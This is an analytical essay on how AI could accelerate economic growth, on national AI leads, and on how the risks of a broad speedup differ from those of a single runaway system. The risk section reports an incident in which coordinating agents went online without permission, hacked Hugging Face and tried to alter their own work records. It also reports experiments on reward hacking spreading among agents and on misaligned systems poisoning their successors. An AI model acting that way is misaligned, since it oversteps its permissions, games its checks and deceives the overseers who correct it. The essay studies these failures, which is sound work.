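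Tom Davidson made an earlier forecast in 2023 by simulating how computing power, investment and automation reinforce one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he forecast AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. This forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and firms could take much longer to use it.

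Surveys produce much lower forecasts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast the American economy first as they expected it to develop, and then under a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 while matching their cost and reliability, and it shortens years of research to months or days.

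The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a broader question, how important AI will be by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would matter about as much as electricity, and a 35% chance that it would matter more, as much as farming or even the rise of humans.

| Forecast | Date | Method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
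| Davidson | 2023 | Simulation | Time from AI able to do 20% of jobs to 100% | About 3 years |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Judgement | Progress in biology and medicine after powerful AI | 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | March 2025 | Growth of research effort | Technological progress in general | A century in a decade or less |
| Davidson and colleagues | 2026 | Growth model | Time to a singularity if AI does all software research and 5% of other work | About 6 years |
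| Binder | 2026 | Records of trade between industries | Possible growth after full automation | Output doubles about every year |
| Jones and Tonetti | 2026 | Growth model with weak links | US growth | 2.5% by 2075, or 9.6% by 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | October 2025 to February 2026 | Survey | US GDP growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49 | 2.5% in both; 3.3% and 3.5% in the rapid scenario |
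| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | Same | Survey | Same | 2.5% and 3.0%; 3.7% and 5.3% in the rapid scenario |
| Karger and colleagues, superforecasters | Same | Survey | Same | 2.5% in both; 3.7% and 4.0% in the rapid scenario |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Survey | AI's importance by 2040 | 35% chance that it exceeds electricity's |

Several of these results assume that AI can already do certain things, so the six years and the yearly doubling are not predictions for the 2030s. In the table, only the survey forecasts without a scenario report what a group of people expects to happen to growth.

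Expectations had hardly become more dramatic by the autumn. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about 80% of each group it asked expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026. The $44 trillion figure comes from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who was describing singularity-like conditions. To reach it, American GDP would have to grow by 8% a year from about $30 trillion in 2025. If the figure includes inflation, it is less startling, because ordinary growth of 5% a year before adjusting for inflation would already bring GDP to $38 trillion.

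### Why economists and AI researchers disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement over growth forecasts is about AI and has little to do with economics, so people who expect AI to develop in the same way would forecast similar growth. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variation in economists' forecasts. For growth up to 2030, 16.1% of the variation came from economists expecting different growth in the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about which scenario was likely. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

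This is good evidence that economists disagree among themselves mainly about the economy, but it doesn't rule out Cunningham's explanation for the gap between economists and the heads of AI companies. Two people can accept the rapid scenario while one imagines machines just past human ability and the other imagines machines far beyond it. The survey had no separate scenario for an intelligence explosion. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may miss the most extreme beliefs, and that showing respondents charts of past growth may have pulled their forecasts towards the historical average.

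Beliefs about AI capability clearly differ. The average economist in the survey gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. *Introducing LEAP* puts the figure for the average expert on another panel at 23%, though a reader disputes that interpretation of the answers. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the closest match, so the 14% is the chance that the panel would choose the rapid scenario, not the chance that everything in it comes true.

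But different assumptions about AI capability can't explain most of the gap between the surveys and the growth models. Even when told to assume the rapid scenario, the AI experts forecast growth of only 5.3% a year in the late 2040s. In GATE's default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. The economists expected TFP to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progressed rapidly. A decade of growth at that rate would equal about 25 years of progress at a normal rate of 1% a year, which is a quarter of what MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast.

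The AI experts gave the same figure for TFP as the economists, although they expected GDP to grow almost two percentage points faster. If their answers are consistent, they expect the extra growth to come from more machines and AI labour, since they also expect fewer people to work.

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a convincing reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but less so for the late 2040s, which in the rapid scenario are at least 15 years after AI surpasses people at most tasks. Electric motors went from supplying under 5% of American factory power to more than half in about 20 years. Growth of only 3.5% that late would probably also require lasting weak links or strict limits on AI.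 The economists were far from certain, and their combined forecasts for the rapid scenario put about a one in ten chance on growth above 8.4%.

### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI itself would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened.

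| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
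| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Most of the other forecasters were less optimistic than Todd about both tests, so their errors were larger. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would take six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. But it underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

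Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two causes. First, AI progress sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, an equally large improvement would take a score of 10% to 20%, but he had been adding roughly the same two percentage points and expecting something closer to 12%.

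Forecasts for shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the best model scored 72.6%. They underestimated the score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. The errors were mostly in the same direction as those Todd found, but smaller. Even so, AI can come close to a year-end forecast within weeks. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

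Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The two companies' $100 billion in revenue is about 0.1% of world output, so someone who greatly underestimated AI's abilities could still have forecast economic growth accurately. These underestimates are a good reason to take early dates for powerful AI more seriously, but only indirect evidence about how fast other technologies will improve once such AI exists.

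Forecasts of technological progress across the economy remain almost entirely untested because most concern 2030 or later, or begin only when AI reaches a level it has not clearly reached. One bet with a firm deadline is on whether, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person will rise within one year to at least 15% above its previous peak. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against, which implies a chance of about 20%. Even sustained growth of 15% a year would be less than the 19% needed to double output in four years.

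## Where the acceleration happens and who gets ahead

Most growth forecasts treat the United States or the world as a single economy, so they don't predict who would gain. Even a tenfold speed-up could leave the ranking of firms and countries much as it is if everyone's technology improves together, but a firm or country that speeds up alone could turn a short lead into an enormous one.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sharing

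Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that no single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He restated the argument in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up the world economy and that some places would gain more than others, but he rejected the idea of a "local explosion", in which one small project's machine that loses to an ordinary person becomes able, within weeks, to take over the world.

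Hanson argued that intelligence just means being good at many mental tasks, and that each task draws on many separate skills, or "modules". A system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. He also thought a clever overall design matters much less than getting many details right. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable design do hugely better than another.

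The project also has competitors who are improving software and usually sell their improvements, which lets everyone build on them. To outgrow the world, the project would have to innovate faster than everyone else put together. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but that feedback loop also works outside the project. The project could keep its improvements secret, but then it would lose the revenue it needs to grow.

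Yudkowsky agrees that sharing knowledge stops any country from getting far ahead. If knowledge makes further knowledge easier to find, the most advanced country should keep widening its lead, but it doesn't because other countries soon adopt its discoveries. When he wrote in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced.

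But Yudkowsky doesn't expect sharing to stop an AI that improves itself from getting ahead. He compares it to the ancestors of humans, whose lead over chimpanzees kept growing because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to other species. An AI's improvements to its own code might be just as hard to pass on if rival systems work very differently. The AI might also have no reason to sell a discovery if it could use it to overtake everyone within days, because keeping it would be worth more than any buyer could offer.

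Hanson's view of modules looks weaker than it did in 2014, because a single language model can now do many kinds of work. Almost all such models use the same basic design, the transformer, which came from Google. Still, some AI development is as piecemeal as he expected. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes engineers at the company Mechanize who each spend a week building a training exercise to fix a single failure in a leading model.

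Hanson's view of sharing has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Google published the transformer, and its rivals adopted it. Yudkowsky conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their makers shared improvements, and this made a widely shared takeoff more plausible to him.

AI companies partly avoid having to choose between secrecy and revenue by selling access to their models while keeping many of their training methods secret. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's report on its research. But selling access lets rivals learn from the models' answers.

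### How rivals keep up

A rival can copy an AI company's published ideas, hire its staff, steal its secrets or train on its models' answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow in this way.

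Copying can be quick once people know that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less computing power.

But leaders copy from followers too, and researchers change jobs in both directions. If a new method makes both companies twice as efficient, a leader with ten times the follower's computing power keeps its full advantage. The follower also has to train a new model, which may take three months, while the leader keeps improving.

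Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, whereas 4 billion can be enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut a follower's computing needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Very small models lose much of the original model's skill. R1 scored 80% on one mathematics test, while the smallest model trained on its answers scored 29%.

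Companies also give models away. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and most leading Chinese AI companies release their best models this way. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, though its founder would use Anthropic's models if cost were no problem. Models some months behind the best can therefore spread much of AI's economic benefit.

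### How far behind the followers are

In most tests run in 2026, the followers were four to eight months behind. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, and AISI, its British counterpart, ran some of these tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more results, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a recent figure for China. In the table, a closed model is one that people can use only through the company that made it.

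| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind American ones | Late 2026 | 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the best models | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
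| Open-weight models behind closed ones, in cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, in cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Some measures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a Stanford report that found a difference of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models at coding the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest leading models in cybersecurity.

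A difference of a few per cent on a test can represent many months of work, and a model can be good at building websites without being good at finding security flaws. Followers may also do better on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

These figures also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. Suppose the leader uses each new model for three months before releasing it, and its rival releases models at once. A rival that looks six months behind is then nine months behind. Keeping models private also slows followers, because they have nothing new to distil. ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies held back each model for another six months, the balance between the two countries might hardly change.

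Several competing American companies are ahead of China. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one broad index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model scored 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Computing power, money and chip controls

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute, which also counts better software, has been growing tenfold a year. At that pace, a country with equally good software but a sixteenth of the computing power would be about 14 months behind. ChinaTalk estimates a similar lag for a China that couldn't follow American companies. The match may be partly luck, since the American total is divided among several companies.

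A company with more computing power can run more experiments, train larger models and use more AI systems as researchers. Those AI researchers could widen the gap in ability between American and Chinese companies even if the ratio of their computing power stayed the same. American companies also have far more money to spend on computing power. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

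The American government restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies have partly got around this by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the US Commerce Department has tightened the rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it has fewer chips. Anthropic has also strengthened its defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. The Tom's Hardware article suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months.

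These controls may become less effective as China makes more of its own chips. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but it was less sure about the longer run.

### Which feedback loops spread power

If software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, one company could own almost everything required: the models, the algorithms and the chips already in its data centres. In that case, Forethought expects power to go to whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States.

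If progress also requires better chips, the leader depends on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If an AI company offered it poor terms, ASML could wait and work with the runner-up. If progress also requires many more factories, mines and power stations, countries that can build quickly gain influence, and Forethought names China and the Gulf states. Progress that depends on chips or construction also involves longer delays, which give rivals more time to catch up.

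Reed adds that an isolated AI company might never become good at most kinds of work. AI learns a skill by practising it, and outside coding, the necessary records mostly don't exist. The internet is full of code, but it contains only descriptions of how people negotiate a deal or run a company. Learning more efficiently doesn't help without data to learn from, and a simulation would have to predict how customers or opponents react, which is what the AI needs to find out. Reed concludes that AI companies must put their models to work across the economy.

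Even in programming, an AI can improve its test scores without becoming more useful. Reed points out that on one well-known test, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

If Reed is right, manufacturers, hospitals and armies can bargain with AI companies because they hold records of real work. AI's recent results in mathematics don't contradict him, since a computer can check a proof without any customers. Widespread use could still favour one AI company, because the one with the most customers gets the most experience. Reed also suggests that AI companies might take over one industry after another and run the businesses themselves.

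Reed's argument is weaker for an AI that learns on the job as quickly as a person does, because it would need only brief contact with each industry. He doubts that researchers could design such an AI without real problems to test it on, but a modest range of problems might be enough.

### What a head start is worth

A lead in time is worth more when growth is faster. Suppose two economies follow the same growth path, but one is ahead by six months or two years. The table shows how much more the leader produces.

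| Growth of both economies | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1% more | 4% more |
| 10% a year | 5% more | 21% more |
| Doubling every year | 41% more | 4 times as much |
| Doubling every three months | 4 times as much | 256 times as much |

Binder argues that a two-year head start could give a country a large military advantage because it would have four times its rival's output. But that figure applies only once both economies double every year. In the more cautious version of Binder's transition model, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, and a two-year lead at that pace means about 38% more output.

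A lead in AI models does not guarantee a lead in production. If a country's models are six months ahead but its rival builds robots and power stations faster, the rival may still produce more.

This arithmetic makes it hard to say how large a lead is enough. A seven-month lead is worth about 1% of output at 2% growth, but 50% if output doubles every year. Dario Amodei has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big the lead would have to be before the country could safely slow down, and getting no clear answer.

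### Could one country outgrow the rest?

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio. Superexponential growth can turn a modest advantage into nearly all of the world's output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts with countries that neither trade nor share technology, and whose growth rates are proportional to their size:

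output after t years = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose k is 0.001, the leader starts with an output of 60, and a single rival starts with 40. The leader then grows by 6% a year at first and the rival by 4%. After ten years they produce 150 and 67, so the leader's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 69%. After 16 years they produce 1,500 and 111, and the leader's share is 93%. The rival stays about eight years behind, but the gap in output keeps growing because growth speeds up.

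Trade makes it harder for a single country to get ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded freely with each other, their combined economy would be three times as large and would outgrow the American one. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share through AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

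No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought imagines that every country's output might fall to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a government might accept the loss.

The spread of technology is a bigger obstacle. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology invented elsewhere, and it would be hard to stop a foreign buyer from taking a robot apart. American AI companies would also want to use factories and workers abroad. For example, their AI might show German workers how to build robots in an existing factory, so the technology would be in Germany from the start. The American government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue.

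Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to try, by extending today's chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries. Members of that bloc might hesitate, because a majority of them could later shut out the others.

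A country that got far ahead might lose its lead once technology approached its limits and others caught up. But it could make the lead permanent by claiming most of the resources in space, which are far greater than Earth's, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

### Does copying speed up too?

Suppose invention becomes ten times as fast but copying still takes six months. A follower is then behind by what used to be five years of progress. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the delay shrinks to about 18 days, and the follower is behind by what used to be six months of progress, the same gap as before the speedup.

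Copying should speed up somewhat. In a fast-growing economy, new products reach foreign buyers sooner, and an AI that can design a machine should also be able to work out how an existing one was made. But followers need AI nearly as good as the leader's. Engineers without it might spend months or years copying a product that was already obsolete.

Leaks could also become rarer. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that once AI replaces human researchers, hardly anyone will be left to leak secrets or spy. The same reader thought that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

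How fast followers can copy will therefore depend a lot on who can use the best AI. They could copy quickly if several companies sold their best models abroad, or if open-weight models stayed only a few months behind. Copying would be much harder if one company had the best model and kept it for itself.

Copying seems to have sped up less than invention so far. Chinese models are still about as many months behind as they have been on average since 2023, although AI has been improving faster. If the leaders all improved 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR found at Anthropic, a seven-month lag would equal about 13 months of progress at the earlier pace. The estimates of the lag are too rough to be sure that copying has sped up less.

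A single company could control the spread of its technology more easily than a country, because it could refuse any sale that helped its rivals. But to outgrow the world, it would need more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital, which are worth about $400 trillion. Forethought imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a rival matches its AI. The company's capital would have to double every month to pass $400 trillion in time. At Binder's rate of about one doubling a year, reaching $400 trillion would take nearly nine years.

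## How the risks differ from those of a single runaway system

If one company's AI improved itself far beyond everyone else's, a single mistake at that company could harm the whole world. If AI instead speeds up thousands of laboratories and firms, each mistake will probably do less harm, but many more people will be able to make one. The table compares the two cases for five kinds of harm, based on rough judgements about typical cases.

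| Harm | Case | How suddenly it comes | Warning | Who has to err | Can people correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Single system | Days to months | Little, mostly inside one company | One developer | Probably not |
| Loss of control | Whole economy | Years, with some sudden failures | Many smaller failures first | Many developers, or the maker of one widely used model | Often, until essential services depend on the systems |
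| Misuse | Single system | Suddenly | Little | Whoever controls or steals the system | Depends on the weapon |
| Misuse | Whole economy | Suddenly and repeatedly | Some, from earlier attacks | Any one of a great many users | Software mostly, a pandemic hardly |
| War | Single system | Suddenly, perhaps before the system is finished | Short and unreliable | One government that strikes first | Hardly |
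| War | Whole economy | After years of building weapons | Visible factories and tests | Governments that fail to agree | Only before fighting starts |
| Concentration of power | Single system | Weeks to months | Little if the project is secret | A few leaders | Hardly |
| Concentration of power | Whole economy | Years | Visible in laws, ownership and staffing | Many institutions | Yes, while others still hold power |
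| Gradual loss of influence | Single system | Sudden loss of control would probably come first | – | – | – |
| Gradual loss of influence | Whole economy | Decades, or years if growth is very fast | Plenty, but easy to misread | Nearly everyone, a little at a time | Yes at first, then less and less |

### Losing control of one system or of many

The classic fear is that a developer trains a system that pursues something other than what people intended, and finds out too late to stop it. Chan and colleagues argue that automating AI research makes this more likely. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A system with the wrong goals could also "poison" its successors while helping to develop them.

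An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 had features of both cases, because many agents failed together but only one company had made a mistake. The company had roughly 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, working on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. People found out and investigated, which they might not have been able to do with a far more capable system.

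Having many AI systems protects people only if the systems don't all fail at once. Suppose ten AI reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all ten could miss it once in ten. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives shared blind spots as a reason why local failures might spread when essential institutions depend on the same models and infrastructure.

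Systems can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. They could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

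Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the work, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected.

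Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each to cheat. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

These results are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave together, but weaker evidence that a catastrophe could spread through an economy. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An economy that used several very different models would therefore be harder to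 corrupt than one that relied on copies of the most susceptible model.

### When dangers arrive before defences

Faster technological progress across an economy is dangerous even if every AI system does what its user asks, because AI can speed up the design of weapons and defences more than their delivery. A weapon can do harm as soon as one person can use it, but a defence often has to reach millions of people before it works.

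Chan and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller in digital fields, where attack and defence could both move at AI speed and keep pace. But in biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, and a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to make, ship and administer each dose of vaccine.

Suppose infections double every five days, and a vaccine takes 60 days to design and 100 days to make and deliver. If nothing slowed the outbreak, one infection could grow to about four billion in those 160 days. If AI cut the design time to a single day, the vaccine would arrive after 101 days, when there would be about a million infections. Even instant design would leave about a million, because making and delivering the vaccine would still take 100 days. In reality, people would change their behaviour, and filtered air or stockpiled masks could help before anyone had identified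 the virus.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent emergency tests the claim about digital defences. In early August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to take over servers that run PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that a small group kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while they prepared a fix, which changed about 200 files. Details leaked shortly before the planned release, and the PHP team rushed out the fix on October 21.

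Defenders had a long head start, although attackers had some knowledge too. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on October 17, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026). The worst confirmed campaign took control of 24 firewalls in four countries. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports that three weeks after the fix there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and no sign of mass exploitation.

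This outcome supports what Chan and colleagues say about finding flaws, since AI gave the defenders a lead of weeks. Installing the fix was much slower. Two weeks after its release, about 29 million of 46 million servers were still vulnerable, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) adds that 73% of installations ran versions that PHP's developers no longer supported. The PHP Foundation, which looks after the language, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Its team had known of the underlying problem for two years without realizing how serious it was.

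Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that human organisations could slow defenders down even in cybersecurity, and industry figures suggest they do. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites estimates that the average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to about seven in 2025. Meanwhile, the median time organisations took to finish installing fixes rose from 32 to 43 days.

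Because so many servers were unprotected, the difficulty of the attack probably did more than the fix to prevent a disaster. An attacker has to adapt the code to each target's memory layout. Hacktron found that leading AI models could do this in hours, but the open models it tested couldn't do it. Open-weight models have been four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so they might manage it by spring 2027, when many servers may still lack the fix.

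We can therefore infer little from the PHP case about the next flaw, which may be easier to exploit or which attackers may find first. In the same month, attackers were installing cryptocurrency-mining software through flaws in the media program Plex, whose makers had released a fix in early August. There will also be many more chances for something to go wrong. The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026) quotes a researcher's count that the first 100,000 publicly catalogued software flaws took 18 and a half years to appear, while another 100,000 appeared in 322 days of 2026.

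Even in software, people can't reverse all the damage. One version of the PHP attack could read passwords and access keys from a server's memory without leaving an obvious trace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that a fix keeps out the next attacker but doesn't stop attackers from using keys they have already stolen. Still, an organisation can change its passwords, whereas nobody can recall a biological virus after its release.

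### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are ones that do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* describes nuclear weapons as a grey ball, because they turned out to be hard to make. If anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and an electric current, cities would soon have been destroyed.

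Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the world has little ability to prevent crimes or to solve global problems together, and people have widely varying motives.

If technology accelerates broadly, the risk of disaster depends heavily on how many people have access to a weapon. Suppose each person who could cause a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The yearly risk is 0.01% with 100 such people and 63% with a million. A broad acceleration could raise the risk both by producing dangerous inventions more often and by giving more people the skill to use them. A single company far ahead of the rest could keep a dangerous discovery secret, but everyone would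 then depend on its judgement and security.

The best objection is that the urn metaphor treats each invention as safe or deadly by itself, when the danger depends on what else people have invented. A virus that would devastate one society might do little harm in another that had clean indoor air and could make vaccines quickly. The hypothesis also sets no date, so no run of safe inventions could refute it. The first objection weakens the claim that devastation is almost inevitable by default, but timing remains a problem because defenses such as air filters must be in place before the virus arrives.

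Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance, but whoever ran them could abuse that power.

### War and the concentration of power

A state that got far ahead in AI might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who foresaw this might threaten or launch a pre-emptive attack. These rivals would have to judge the progress of a secret project inside a data centre, so a false alarm could start a war.

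A broader arms race would be easier to see than a single runaway system, because new weapons need factories, tests and trained crews. Governments would usually have years to negotiate. But a faster arms race produces more kinds of weapons, and a weapon that gave an advantage to whoever struck first could end a long build-up with a sudden attack. Bostrom counts such weapons among the ways a world can be vulnerable.

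Within a country, a small group with secret access to a far superior AI could use it to persuade key officials or outmanoeuvre the institutions meant to restrain it. That becomes harder if many groups have similar AI. Broad automation creates a slower way to seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate. As governments automate those jobs, fewer people need to cooperate. Legislators could see this happening and reverse it if they acted while they still had the power.

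### Slow failure and gradual disempowerment

In a 2019 essay, Paul Christiano described how people might lose control without any single system taking over. AI is easiest to train on measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes or higher profits. It could become very good at reaching those targets without making people safer or better off, and people would gradually lose the ability to tell the difference. Christiano also worried that training would produce systems that seek influence. Many of these systems could fail together during a war or natural disaster, which might turn a gradual loss of control into an abrupt one.

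Robin Hanson objected that people have always had trouble checking the work of experts they hire, and that economists' extensive research on this problem gives little reason to think smarter agents make it catastrophically worse. His objection is strong as long as customers can see results and switch to someone else, but weaker if every available system is trained on the same poor measure. Vaid's faulty test is a small example of such a measure, though the AI reviewer spotted the cheats, which shows that a second check can reveal the problem.

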